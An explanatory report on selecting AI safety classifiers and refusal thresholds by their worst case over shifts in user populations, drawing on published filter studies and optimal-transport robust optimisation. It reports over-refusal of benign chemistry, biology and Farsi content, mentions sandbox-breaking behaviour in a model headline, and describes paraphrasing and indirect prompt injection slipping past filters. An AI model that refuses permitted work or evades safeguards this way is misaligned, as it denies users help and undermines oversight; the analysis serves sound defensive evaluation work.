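# Choosing safety classifiers and refusal policies by their worst case over shifts in the user population

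## How are safety filters and refusal policies chosen today?

A safety classifier, or filter, is a model that scores requests to an AI system, or the system's responses, for harm and triggers blocking or escalation when the score exceeds a threshold. Developers of the most capable AI models now routinely run such filters alongside the main model. Each developer has many candidates to choose from: several classifiers, a range of thresholds for each, and different ways of training the main model to refuse on its own. Developers usually choose the candidate with the best average performance on a sample of past requests. But users change, and the requests a filter receives in use rarely come from exactly the same population as the sample. An alternative rule, from a branch of applied mathematics called distributionally robust optimisation, is to choose the candidate with the best worst-case performance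 across all populations within a set distance of the sample. How much that rule could add depends on how companies choose now and which users they have in mind when setting thresholds.

### What the filters look at

An input filter screens the user's prompt before the main model answers, and an output filter screens the answer before the user sees it. Some products have only one of the two. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison run with the chip maker NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis points out that blocking a prompt early saves the computation needed to generate a reply, while an output filter can catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests.

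Some answers look harmful only when read alongside the prompt. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both together and updates its score as the main model writes. It needed about 50% more computing than the pair, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it that scans all traffic and passes on the roughly one tenth that looks suspicious. Only the exchange classifier can refuse, so a false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing time but goes unnoticed by users.

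Most of these classifiers output a score, and the developer must choose the threshold above which a request is flagged. A common method is to set a limit on false alarms. The developer collects requests known to be harmless, scores them, and places the threshold so that only a permitted share α scores above it. The threshold is then the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores. With 1,000 harmless requests and α = 1%, ten score above it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies this procedure to records of whole sessions. At the 1% setting, one classifier that gives whole-number scores flagged only 23 of 3,846 harmless records, although the limit allowed 38, because ties between scores can keep the flagged share below the limit.

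Another family of filters takes a written policy as input and reasons about whether content violates it, so a company can change what the filter blocks by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on two such models, the gpt-oss-safeguard pair, acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that reasoning about every piece of content takes too much time and computing. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out what its own reasoning filter should examine. Thresholds are also hard to set for reasoning filters. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such filter's scores were at zero or one, which left almost no room for adjustment. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the filter kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

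Developers can also train the main model to decline requests itself. This behaviour has no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to compare trained versions of the model, and the comparison depends heavily on the test conversations. OpenAI reports that its open model gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output on every request for non-violent illicit advice in its standard test. In a newer test, which OpenAI made harder and closer to real traffic, the model did so in 69% of conversations in the corresponding category.

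All of these mechanisms produce a refusal policy, a rule that maps each request to answering or refusing. (Refusing can be mild. When a biology filter fires on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, a less capable model answers instead.)

### Two errors and their price

A filter's miss rate *m* is the share of harmful requests it lets through, and its over-refusal rate *r* is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces *m* and increases *r*. How much each rate matters depends on the prevalence *p*, the share of all requests that are harmful.

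In ordinary use few requests are harmful, so even a small over-refusal rate can wrongly block many requests. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a phishing filter that sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At 1.5% it would send 750, but the difference would barely show in a test with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails.

Let *M* be the cost of one miss and *R* the cost of one over-refusal. The expected loss per request is then

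L = p × M × m + (1 − p) × R × r

or, in words, prevalence × miss cost × miss rate, plus (1 − prevalence) × refusal cost × over-refusal rate. Average-case selection means choosing the candidate with the lowest L on the reference population, which is the distribution of requests behind the evaluation sample.

Suppose filter A misses 5% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones, while filter B misses 20% and blocks 0.1%. Count each over-refusal as one unit of loss and each miss as 100. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the total loss over 10,000 requests is about 5 + 100 = 105 units for A and 20 + 10 = 30 for B, so B is better. If ten in 10,000 are harmful, the totals are about 150 for A and 210 for B, and the company should prefer A. The two filters are equally good at a prevalence of about six in 10,000. Only the ratio of pM to (1 − p)R affects the ranking, so at these low prevalences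 a tenfold rise in harmful requests has nearly the same effect on it as a tenfold rise in the loss from each miss.

The formula is ordinary decision theory, but M is hard to set, and companies choose it largely by judgement. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that the company's classifiers block on purpose. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It went further in biology, releasing the model with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse there could be catastrophic (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). That implies a very large M, which justifies a great deal of over-refusal. The balance shifts as classifiers improve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Claude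 Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before.

### How two laboratories set their thresholds

Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds so that 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with an AI model, would trigger a refusal. (In the two-stage design, they applied the 0.1% target to the second classifier alone.) They then compared designs by how seldom testers got past them and how much computation each design used. This approach limits one term of the loss and then reduces the other, so it doesn't require specifying M or R.

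The 0.1% figure is strictly a flag rate, p(1 − m) + (1 − p)r, which counts correct refusals as well as wrong ones. When harmful requests are rare, the over-refusal rate cannot be much above 0.1%.

They then measured the same systems on Anthropic's production traffic. The older pair of input and output classifiers refused 0.073% of it, the exchange classifier 0.038% and the two-stage version 0.036%. Thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat therefore refused between about a third and three quarters of that share on the company's own traffic. Users saw fewer refusals than intended, but a lower threshold might have caught more harm at the intended refusal rate. The final design runs a probe, a small classifier that works on the main model's internal activations, and then combines the probe's score with that of a second classifier. It flagged 0.05% of traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January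 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic without acting on it. The paper reports the WildChat setting for the earlier designs but not for this one, so the 0.05% is little evidence of how well a WildChat threshold carries over.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. Over-refusal of ordinary requests had a weight of 50 and misses had a weight of 5. Over-refusal of harmless security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of only 2, because the team considered blocking a few of these acceptable.

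A ratio of 50 to 5 corresponds to (1 − p)R being ten times pM, though the paper does not do this arithmetic. A miss is then about 100 times as bad as an over-refusal if one request in 1,000 is harmful, and about 1,000 times as bad if one in 10,000 is. The weights are consistent with either belief, and the error rates alone cannot show which is right.

The choice of weights affected the ranking. The team first gave misses a weight of 1, found that this led to very high miss rates, and raised the weight to 5. This change moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model prompted to act as a filter, from eighth place to first. Its own error rates stayed the same because it answers only yes or no and has no threshold.

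Kramár and colleagues also deliberately tested on distributions that differed from the validation data, so that no threshold could be tuned to the test. Many evaluations omit this step. For example, the harmless short prompts in the test were all about coding, while the harmless validation prompts were unrelated to it. For most of the probes, neither the training nor the validation data included long inputs. In the test, the harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens (word fragments), mostly code, whereas the short attack requests stayed below 10,000.

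| Probe | Misses, short inputs | Misses, long inputs | Over-refusals, short inputs | Over-refusals, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the input | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, scored by its highest tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe (highest average over a short window) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
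| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The first two probes perform reasonably well on short inputs but fail almost completely on long ones. Both average over the whole input, so a harmful request inside a large body of code barely changes the score. Scoring by the highest tokens fixes this but wrongly flags long harmless inputs, presumably because they contain many more tokens that could score high by chance. Training on long inputs also worked, but training cost 22 times as much. The selected probe performed nearly as well without training on long inputs.

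What strikes me less as a detail than as a warning is the summary number.

The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, yet its weighted test error was 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe. The weighted error stayed low despite this failure because it averaged over many conditions and gave most of the weight to over-refusal.

### How the population can change

The deployment population, the distribution of requests the filter receives in use, can differ from the reference population in three ways, and each affects a different part of the loss.

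The requests can change while their harmfulness and its frequency stay the same, and this can change m and r. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, to set a jailbreak detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless prompts. On harmless prompts that real users had typed into a public chatbot, taken from the ToxicChat dataset, the detector flagged between 12% and 27% at the same threshold, depending on which language model it was protecting.

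Prevalence can change while m and r stay fixed. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a filter in which Anthropic's model assesses its own conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. If those rates hold everywhere and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the filter catches 0.8 harmful conversations on average for about 100 false alarms. If ten in 10,000 are harmful, it catches about eight, still with about 100 false alarms. Such a rise is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from September 2026 that found AI-assisted attacks spreading from state-backed groups to criminals and hacktivists. Test sets are a poor guide to prevalence. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, while Artificial Analysis notes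 that 200 of the 450 prompts in XSTest, a set built to expose over-refusal, are unsafe.

Finally, the definition of a harmful request can change even when users' requests stay the same. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier to exempt benign uses, and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, biology requests handed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Part of that drop came from the classifier getting better at telling cases apart, not from the new rules alone. But an evaluation sample labelled under the old rules would now give the wrong error rates, even if its requests were still typical.

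A filter can also face several populations on the same day. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when its safeguards intervened. Few ordinary users send such questions, so an average over all users gives them little weight, but a threshold chosen by that average may make the model nearly useless to a chemistry student. Average-case selection fits the threshold to the mix of people in the sample, and to the prevalence and rules at the time the company collected it. The company still has to decide which other populations the threshold should suit, and how far they may differ from the sample.

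## How much do user populations change, and what does that do to a filter?

Few companies publish their users' requests, so researchers studying how user populations change depend on a handful of public collections. One is WildChat, the set of real chats that Anthropic used to set its thresholds. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to keep their conversations, and the dataset includes the time and approximate location of each conversation. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses this information to split WildChat into smaller populations and measure how much they differ.

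### Differences inside one collection of chats

Seegmiller and Preum took the first prompt and reply from each of about 479,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and divided them by time, user group and place. They split the collection into 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts. They treated each IP address as one user and grouped users by how early they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. They also chose nine cities and regions with enough data, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Each of the 192 test settings pairs a training population with a different target population.

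Their main measure of similarity, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1. It turns each prompt into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and compares how often the two populations fall into each cluster. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

| What separates the populations | Settings | Similarity | Comparisons lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
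| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The last three columns come from pairwise comparisons of models. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models on each of 27 training populations, for 81 models in total. For every target population, they also trained a comparison model on that population's own prompts. Both models then answered the same 100 prompts from the target population, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

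The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is therefore the share of these head-to-head comparisons that the model from the wrong population lost. The 88% figure is the same share for places alone. Neither figure measures a fall in accuracy or how much worse the losing answers were, since a model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison.

Similarity is a poor predictor of how much a shift hurts a model. User groups resemble each other more than time periods do, yet the models lost twice as many comparisons across user groups. The test's design probably explains part of this. In the time settings, the rival model's training data go back to the start of the collection, so both models learn from many of the same months. In the other settings, only the rival trained on data from the target group, and that data may have included other prompts from the people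 in the test set, since Seegmiller and Preum report separating training and test prompts but not users.

A few prolific users may also explain some of the gap between places. High-volume users often reused templates, and both sample prompts the paper prints from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sport. The 0.05 is weak evidence that Pennsylvanians differ from Parisians, and better evidence that a small population can look very unusual when a few people send much of its traffic. The same is true of a product with a few large business customers.

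As the time between training and use grew, the populations became less similar and the models lost more often. For example, one model trained on the first few periods lost 53% of its comparisons four periods later and won 30%. In a small sample that the researchers read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and to specify the format of the answer.

How much a population has changed also depends on the measure. Seegmiller and Preum tried one based on how well a model fine-tuned on one population predicts the text of another. By that measure, different user groups were slightly closer to each other than random samples were. This is a problem when protecting a filter against all populations within a set distance, because the choice of measure determines which populations are included.

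The study tested how well small models follow instructions, not how well filters work, and its chats are now more than two years old. It also started from a version of WildChat without the toxic conversations, which are the requests that determine a filter's miss rate. Still, it shows that WildChat mixes quite different populations, so a threshold that flags 0.1% of the whole collection may flag a much larger share of some groups within it.

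### More experts, more false alarms

A filter's over-refusal rate can rise even if the filter doesn't change and every user is harmless. The clearest numbers are in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes the original version of Anthropic's paired input and output classifiers. One pair, trained to block help with chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's traffic.

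Chemistry questions fared worse, and how much worse depended on their difficulty. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Suppose chemistry traffic consists only of these two kinds, and let *w* be the share of expert questions. The over-refusal rate on chemistry is then

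r = (1 − w) × 1.50% + w × 26.05%

If 5% of the questions are expert ones, r is about 2.7%. If the expert share rises to 20%, r rises to about 6.4%, with no change to the filter or to its error rate on either kind of question. Expert questions would then account for about four fifths of the false alarms. (The 5% and 20% are illustrative, because the paper does not estimate the real share.)

The company might not notice this change, which would add less than 0.04 percentage points to the over-refusal rate across all users if chemistry made up 1% of all requests.

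The 26% was measured on exam questions rather than user messages, so it should not be taken as the rate working chemists would face. Sharma and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, which are closer to real use. The main model refused 3.6% of these by itself, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The formula above gives the same figure for an expert share of about 8%, so the size of the illustration is at least realistic.

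The team attributed the errors to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical content, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer errors at the same level of protection. Anthropic has since replaced these classifiers, but the reported effect of Fable 5's safeguards on graduate-level science questions suggests that the problem remained.

Technical language can also make filters miss more harmful content. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that most filters address general conversation, which leaves models exposed to harmful content in fields with a lot of jargon.

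A company that gains users in a new country faces a similar change. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai experiment, Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani put 30 questions about asylum to three language models, once in English and once in Farsi. They had filters score the answers against a written policy. On a scale from 0 to 4, a bilingual human gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 3.06 in English and 2.93 in Farsi. The filter Glider, using the English policy, gave them 2.2 and 1.3. A company that blocked every answer below a fixed Glider score would probably block answers to Farsi speakers more often, even though the human scored the English and Farsi answers about equally.

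This result is suggestive at most, because it rests on one annotator and a single run of Glider. In the same experiment, translating only the policy changed Glider's score by two points or more in 36% to 53% of cases. That is a fault in the filter rather than a change in its users, but it makes any comparison between language groups less reliable.

### How much is just a change of benchmark?

Much of the evidence that filters are fragile comes from training them on some datasets and testing them on others. Their performance often drops sharply, but a new dataset is not the same as a new group of users.

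Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. When the training and test sets both contained prompts from every dataset, as is usual, probes on the open model Llama 3.1 8B scored a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one with probability 0.996. When Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, that probability fell to 0.912. Across the study's four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

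False alarms also varied widely. With the same cutoff score and neither dataset seen in training, the probes flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly but 17.4% of a collection of Enron business emails.

Part of this drop comes from how researchers assemble benchmarks. Of the 17 datasets that Fomin held out in turn, 11 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A probe can therefore score well in the usual test by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, and a separate classifier could identify the dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. Holding out a dataset removes that shortcut, so the drop shows that the usual test was too easy but is weaker evidence of what would happen if a product's users changed. Single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop, since accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin warns that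 the held-out results could underestimate or overestimate accuracy on real traffic.

The study's comparison by type of attack matters more for choosing a filter. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier from Meta, caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in emails or other material the model reads. At a stricter cutoff, Fomin's probe caught 64.7% of the plainly harmful requests and 53.1% of the indirect injections. Their false-alarm rates were similar, at 3.0% for Llama Guard and 3.7% for the probe.

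If a product faced only these two types of attack, Llama Guard would catch more of them than the probe when plainly harmful requests made up more than about 44% of the total, and the probe would catch more below that share. A company could therefore end up with the wrong filter if its attackers changed methods, even if the number of attacks and all four detection rates stayed the same.

A more extreme example comes from PAN, an annual series of text analysis competitions. In one of its 2026 tasks, entrants had to judge whether an AI model's written reasoning was safe. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the queries that prompted the reasoning included openly harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless questions with risky-sounding words.

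One entrant, Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, trained a multilingual classifier called XLM-RoBERTa for the task. It scored 0.834 in validation and 0.448 in the final test. The score, macro F1, balances misses against false alarms and gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight. The training texts were typically 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and in one language. The test texts averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. (Length defeated some of Google DeepMind's probes as well, but in their case the unfamiliar inputs were the long ones.)

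| Method | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Search for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

A developer choosing by validation score would have picked XLM-RoBERTa, although the simpler word-count method did better in the test. The same two methods led in both validation and the test, but in the opposite order, so Condrey's description of the relation between validation and test scores as inverse is too strong. Validation was still useful for discarding weak candidates.

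The change here came from the organisers' choice of test material, not from users changing their behaviour. A live product would rarely see such a large change at once, except perhaps when it launches in many countries on the same day. Condrey's best entry relied mainly on whether the query was harmful and whether the model had refused, without judging the reasoning itself. It scored 0.66, while the winning team scored 0.75.

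### A self-harm detector in real use

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a self-harm detector on Reddit posts, with positive examples from a forum about suicide and negative ones from a forum for teenagers. They then tested it on 20,000 logged real exchanges with language models.

| Test material | Misses | Over-refusals | Flags that were correct |
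|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 4.0% | 1.8% | 98% |
| The same posts, paraphrased by a language model | 30.2% | 1.9% | 97% |
| Logged exchanges | 64.0% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Logged exchanges, after retraining | 6.7% | 0.1% | 82% |

In Zhang and Ren's data, the over-refusal rate fell by about four fifths between the Reddit posts and the logs. This suggests a different problem from the "high level of false refusal" that they blame for making such detectors almost unusable.

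The percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 exchanges involved self-harm, and that the detector caught 32 of them and raised 74 false alarms. In the Reddit test, about half of the posts were positive. This difference in prevalence is enough to explain why so few flags on the logs were correct. If the detector had kept its Reddit error rates, only about a fifth of those flags would have been correct, compared with the actual 30%.

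The real deterioration was in the miss rate, which prevalence cannot explain. The detector missed 57 of the 89 cases. Its overall accuracy still rose from 97% to 99%, because nearly all of the logged exchanges were harmless and it flagged almost none of them. A company that compared only the accuracy figures would have concluded that the detector worked better in deployment.

The paraphrasing experiment suggests that one cause is wording, since fairly small changes seem to have been enough to get posts past the detector. When Zhang and Ren had a language model reword the Reddit posts, misses rose from 4% to 30%, even though more than 98% of the new versions stayed close to the originals by a standard measure of similarity in meaning. Some of the increase may be due to poor paraphrasing, since the model cut a good deal of text from at least one of the posts that the paper prints.

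Retraining on examples from the logs fixed most of the problem. This shows that data from the deployment population helps, but because the training and test examples came from the same logs, it doesn't show how well the new detector would work elsewhere. Zhang and Ren also kept only the exchanges on which all five annotators agreed. Leaving out the ambiguous cases probably makes all the results on the logs look better than they would in practice.

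The users in this study were real, but the study does not show them changing, because the detector's training data never resembled them.

### More attackers since September

Prevalence can change quickly, as it did with AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Experts still saw no such rise on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it said had begun in September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A company that relied on such announcements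 to update its estimate of prevalence could have been about two months late.

The agency gave no figure for the increase, which it attributed largely to freely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Only some of the increase would reach the filters of companies like Anthropic or OpenAI, because attackers who run an open model on their own machines never encounter them. Attackers who buy resold access do send requests through those filters, but from someone else's account.

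How far prevalence must rise to change the best choice of filter depends on where it starts. Filters A and B, from the earlier example, are equally good when about six in 10,000 requests are harmful. A company that started at three in 10,000 would reach that point if its rate doubled, while one that started at one in 10,000 would reach it only if its rate rose sixfold.

The new attackers may also send much the same requests as legitimate users. The agency noted that they were using software "originally designed for red teaming", which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. If so, a security request can become more dangerous even though its wording stays the same, because a larger share of its senders are attackers. Let *q* be that share. Blocking the request does less expected harm than answering it when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × R. If a miss is 100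 times as harmful as an over-refusal, the company should answer the request as long as fewer than about 1% of its senders are attackers, and block it once the share is higher.

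## What is an optimal-transport ambiguity set, and how is its worst case computed?

A company that selects by worst case must decide which changes in its users to guard against. The populations it guards against form the ambiguity set. Defining this set requires a measure of how far apart two populations are. Optimal transport measures that distance by how much one population must change to become the other.

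In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) compare the two populations to piles of sand, and a transport plan to instructions for reshaping one pile into the other.

### Turning one population into another

Suppose a product receives only three kinds of request. In the reference population, 80% are about coding and 20% are school chemistry questions. Then a university signs up, and the mix changes to 70% coding, 10% school chemistry and 20% graduate chemistry, which the reference population did not contain.

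The ground cost is the penalty for turning one request into another. Suppose it is 0.2 between school and graduate chemistry, 0.8 between coding and school chemistry, and 0.9 between coding and graduate chemistry. These numbers are invented, and a real company would have to base them on something like similarity in meaning. The transport plan with the lowest total cost is then as follows.

| From | To coding | To school chemistry | To graduate chemistry | Reference share |
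|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| School chemistry | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Deployment share | 70% | 10% | 20% | 100% |

Each row sums to a share of the reference population and each column to a share of the deployment population. The plan's cost is the sum of each share that moves times its ground cost: 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.11. Other plans lead to the same population. For example, a tenth of all requests could change from coding to school chemistry while all the original school questions became graduate ones, but that would cost 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.12.

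The Wasserstein distance between a reference population P and another population Q is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = minimum over plans of the sum of (share moved from x to y) × c(x, y)

where c is the ground cost. The plan is only bookkeeping. The programmers may all still be programming, and the new questions may all come from new users.

The ambiguity set is the "ball" of radius ε around the reference population P, meaning every population Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ε. The university's population is in the ball if ε is at least 0.11. A ball of radius 0.11 also contains many other populations, such as one in which about 12% of all requests change from coding to graduate chemistry and nothing else changes. When ε = 0, the ball contains only the reference population, so worst-case selection becomes average-case selection.

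Pflug and Wozabal first proposed sets of this kind in 2007, in work on investment portfolios, according to *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018). The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) treats the resulting problem as a game. For filters, the company chooses a filter, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the population in the ball on which that filter does worst.

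### Populations that reweighting leaves out

A popular alternative measures how much the weight of each request has to change. The best-known version is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(Q, P) = sum over requests x of Q(x) × log(Q(x) / P(x))

For graduate chemistry, P(x) is zero and Q(x) is not, so the ratio and the divergence are both infinite. The set therefore excludes the university's population, however large its radius. A Kullback–Leibler set contains only populations that reweight requests already in the reference population. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) give this limitation as a direct motivation for *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, which deals mainly with random processes such as an insurer's reserves.

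The limitation is severe for text because the reference population is usually the evaluation sample, perhaps a few thousand logged prompts, and almost every future prompt will be worded differently from all of them. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection for any problem with many dimensions or little data. A company can partly get around this by sorting prompts into categories and reweighting the categories. That would cover a rise in the share of expert chemistry questions, or in the number of attackers, as long as the sample contained some of each.

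Kullback–Leibler belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences, each of which averages some function of the ratio Q(x)/P(x). Whether an f-divergence allows unseen requests depends on how fast its function grows, as the 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues explains. For Kullback–Leibler and the Pearson chi-squared divergence, the function grows faster than the ratio, so any unseen request makes the divergence infinite. For total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to any event, the function grows more slowly, and the university's population is at a distance of 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence with P and Q swapped also allows unseen requests. But researchers often add a rule that excludes them, so that these sets also only reweight requests already seen.

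Total variation allows new requests but doesn't measure how much they differ from the old ones. It is the same as a Wasserstein distance in which any two different requests are 1 apart, so graduate chemistry is as far from school chemistry as coding is. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in training AI agents, where the populations to compare often barely overlap. Suppose everyone in the reference population asked about school chemistry. If they all switched to either graduate chemistry or coding, the Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite and the total variation would be 1. The Wasserstein distance would be 0.2 for the switch to graduate chemistry and 0.8 for the switch to coding.

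Another drawback of reweighting is that it doesn't change which filter a company chooses when every mistake counts equally. The adversary shifts as much weight as possible onto requests that the filter already gets wrong, and how much it can shift depends only on the radius and the filter's error rate. The filter with the lowest error rate on the reference population therefore also has the lowest worst-case error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, cite a result of this kind by Hu and colleagues. Total variation doesn't help even if it admits new requests, because its worst case adds ε to the error rate of every filter that makes any mistakes.

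This argument fails if misses and over-refusals have different losses. Reweighting can then raise the share of harmful requests, and a change in that share alone reversed the ranking of the two filters in the earlier example.

### Spending the budget on the cheapest mistakes

Some requests that a filter handles correctly are close to ones it gets wrong. A request's margin is the ground cost of moving it to the nearest request that the filter gets wrong. A request that the filter already gets wrong has a margin of zero. Many of the Reddit posts in Zhang and Ren's self-harm study must have had small margins under any ground cost based on meaning, since paraphrasing them was enough to get them past the detector.

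The adversary wants to create as many mistakes as possible without exceeding the transport limit ε. It moves requests only to the nearest point the filter gets wrong, and it doesn't move requests the filter already gets wrong, because any other movement would use up part of the limit unnecessarily. Since every new mistake counts equally, the adversary starts with the requests that have the smallest margins and continues until it reaches the limit.

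Ho-Nguyen and Wright identify this as a fractional knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about filling a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be divided. Let pᵢ be the weight of request i in the sample and vᵢ the part of that weight that the adversary moves. The adversary's problem is to

maximise the sum of vᵢ, subject to: sum of (marginᵢ × vᵢ) ≤ ε, and 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ pᵢ

The adversary's total transport is limited to ε, and moving a request uses up that limit in proportion to the request's margin. Because the adversary can move a fraction of a request's weight, it is always optimal to move the requests with the smallest margins first.

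Suppose filter A (unrelated to the filter A in the earlier prevalence example) is tested on 100 equally weighted requests. It gets 4 wrong, 10 right with a margin of 0.1, and the other 86 right with a margin of 1. Its error rate on the reference population is 4%.

Each request has a weight of 0.01. Moving one of the 10 vulnerable requests therefore costs 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 and adds one percentage point to the error rate. A budget of 0.01 pays for all ten, so up to that point

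worst-case error = 0.04 + 10ε

After that, only requests with a margin of 1 remain, and each further percentage point costs 0.01. The worst-case error is then 0.14 + (ε − 0.01), or

worst-case error = 0.13 + ε

until it reaches 100% at ε = 0.87. The first 0.01 of change in the population can more than triple the error rate, from 4% to 14%, while the next 0.01 adds only one point. The curve for any filter bends in this direction, because the adversary always makes the cheapest mistakes first.

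Chen and colleagues give a general method for N equally weighted points, which they credit to earlier work. The method is to multiply ε by N, then add up the margins, smallest first, until the sum reaches that product. For filter A, an ε of 0.0075 gives a product of 0.75. Seven margins of 0.1 use up 0.7, and the remaining 0.05 covers half of an eighth request, meaning that half the people who would have sent it now send the nearby version that the filter gets wrong. Adding these 7.5 requests to the four original mistakes gives a worst-case error of 11.5%.

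They also show how far the population must move before the error rate can exceed a given limit. For a limit of 10%, this distance is the sum of the ten smallest margins divided by N. Filter A's ten smallest margins are four zeros and six values of 0.1, so its distance is 0.6/100 = 0.006. For a limit of 20%, it is 0.07. A company unsure what ε should be could set the limit at the highest error rate it would accept and compare filters by this distance.

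### The dual formula

The adversary chooses from infinitely many populations, but Blanchet and Murthy proved that a search over a single number gives the same answer. For classification error, their result is

worst-case error = infimum over t > 0 of { εt + E[max(0, 1 − t × margin)] }

The infimum is the lowest value that the expression reaches or approaches as t varies, and E is the average over the reference population. The formula uses no other population, so a company needs only the margins of the requests in its own sample to compute it.

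The formula comes from giving the adversary a penalty of t for each unit of ground cost. For each request, its sensible options are to leave the request alone and gain nothing, or to move it to the nearest mistake and gain one mistake minus a penalty of t × margin. The better option is worth max(0, 1 − t × margin). The term εt is the penalty for using the whole budget ε.

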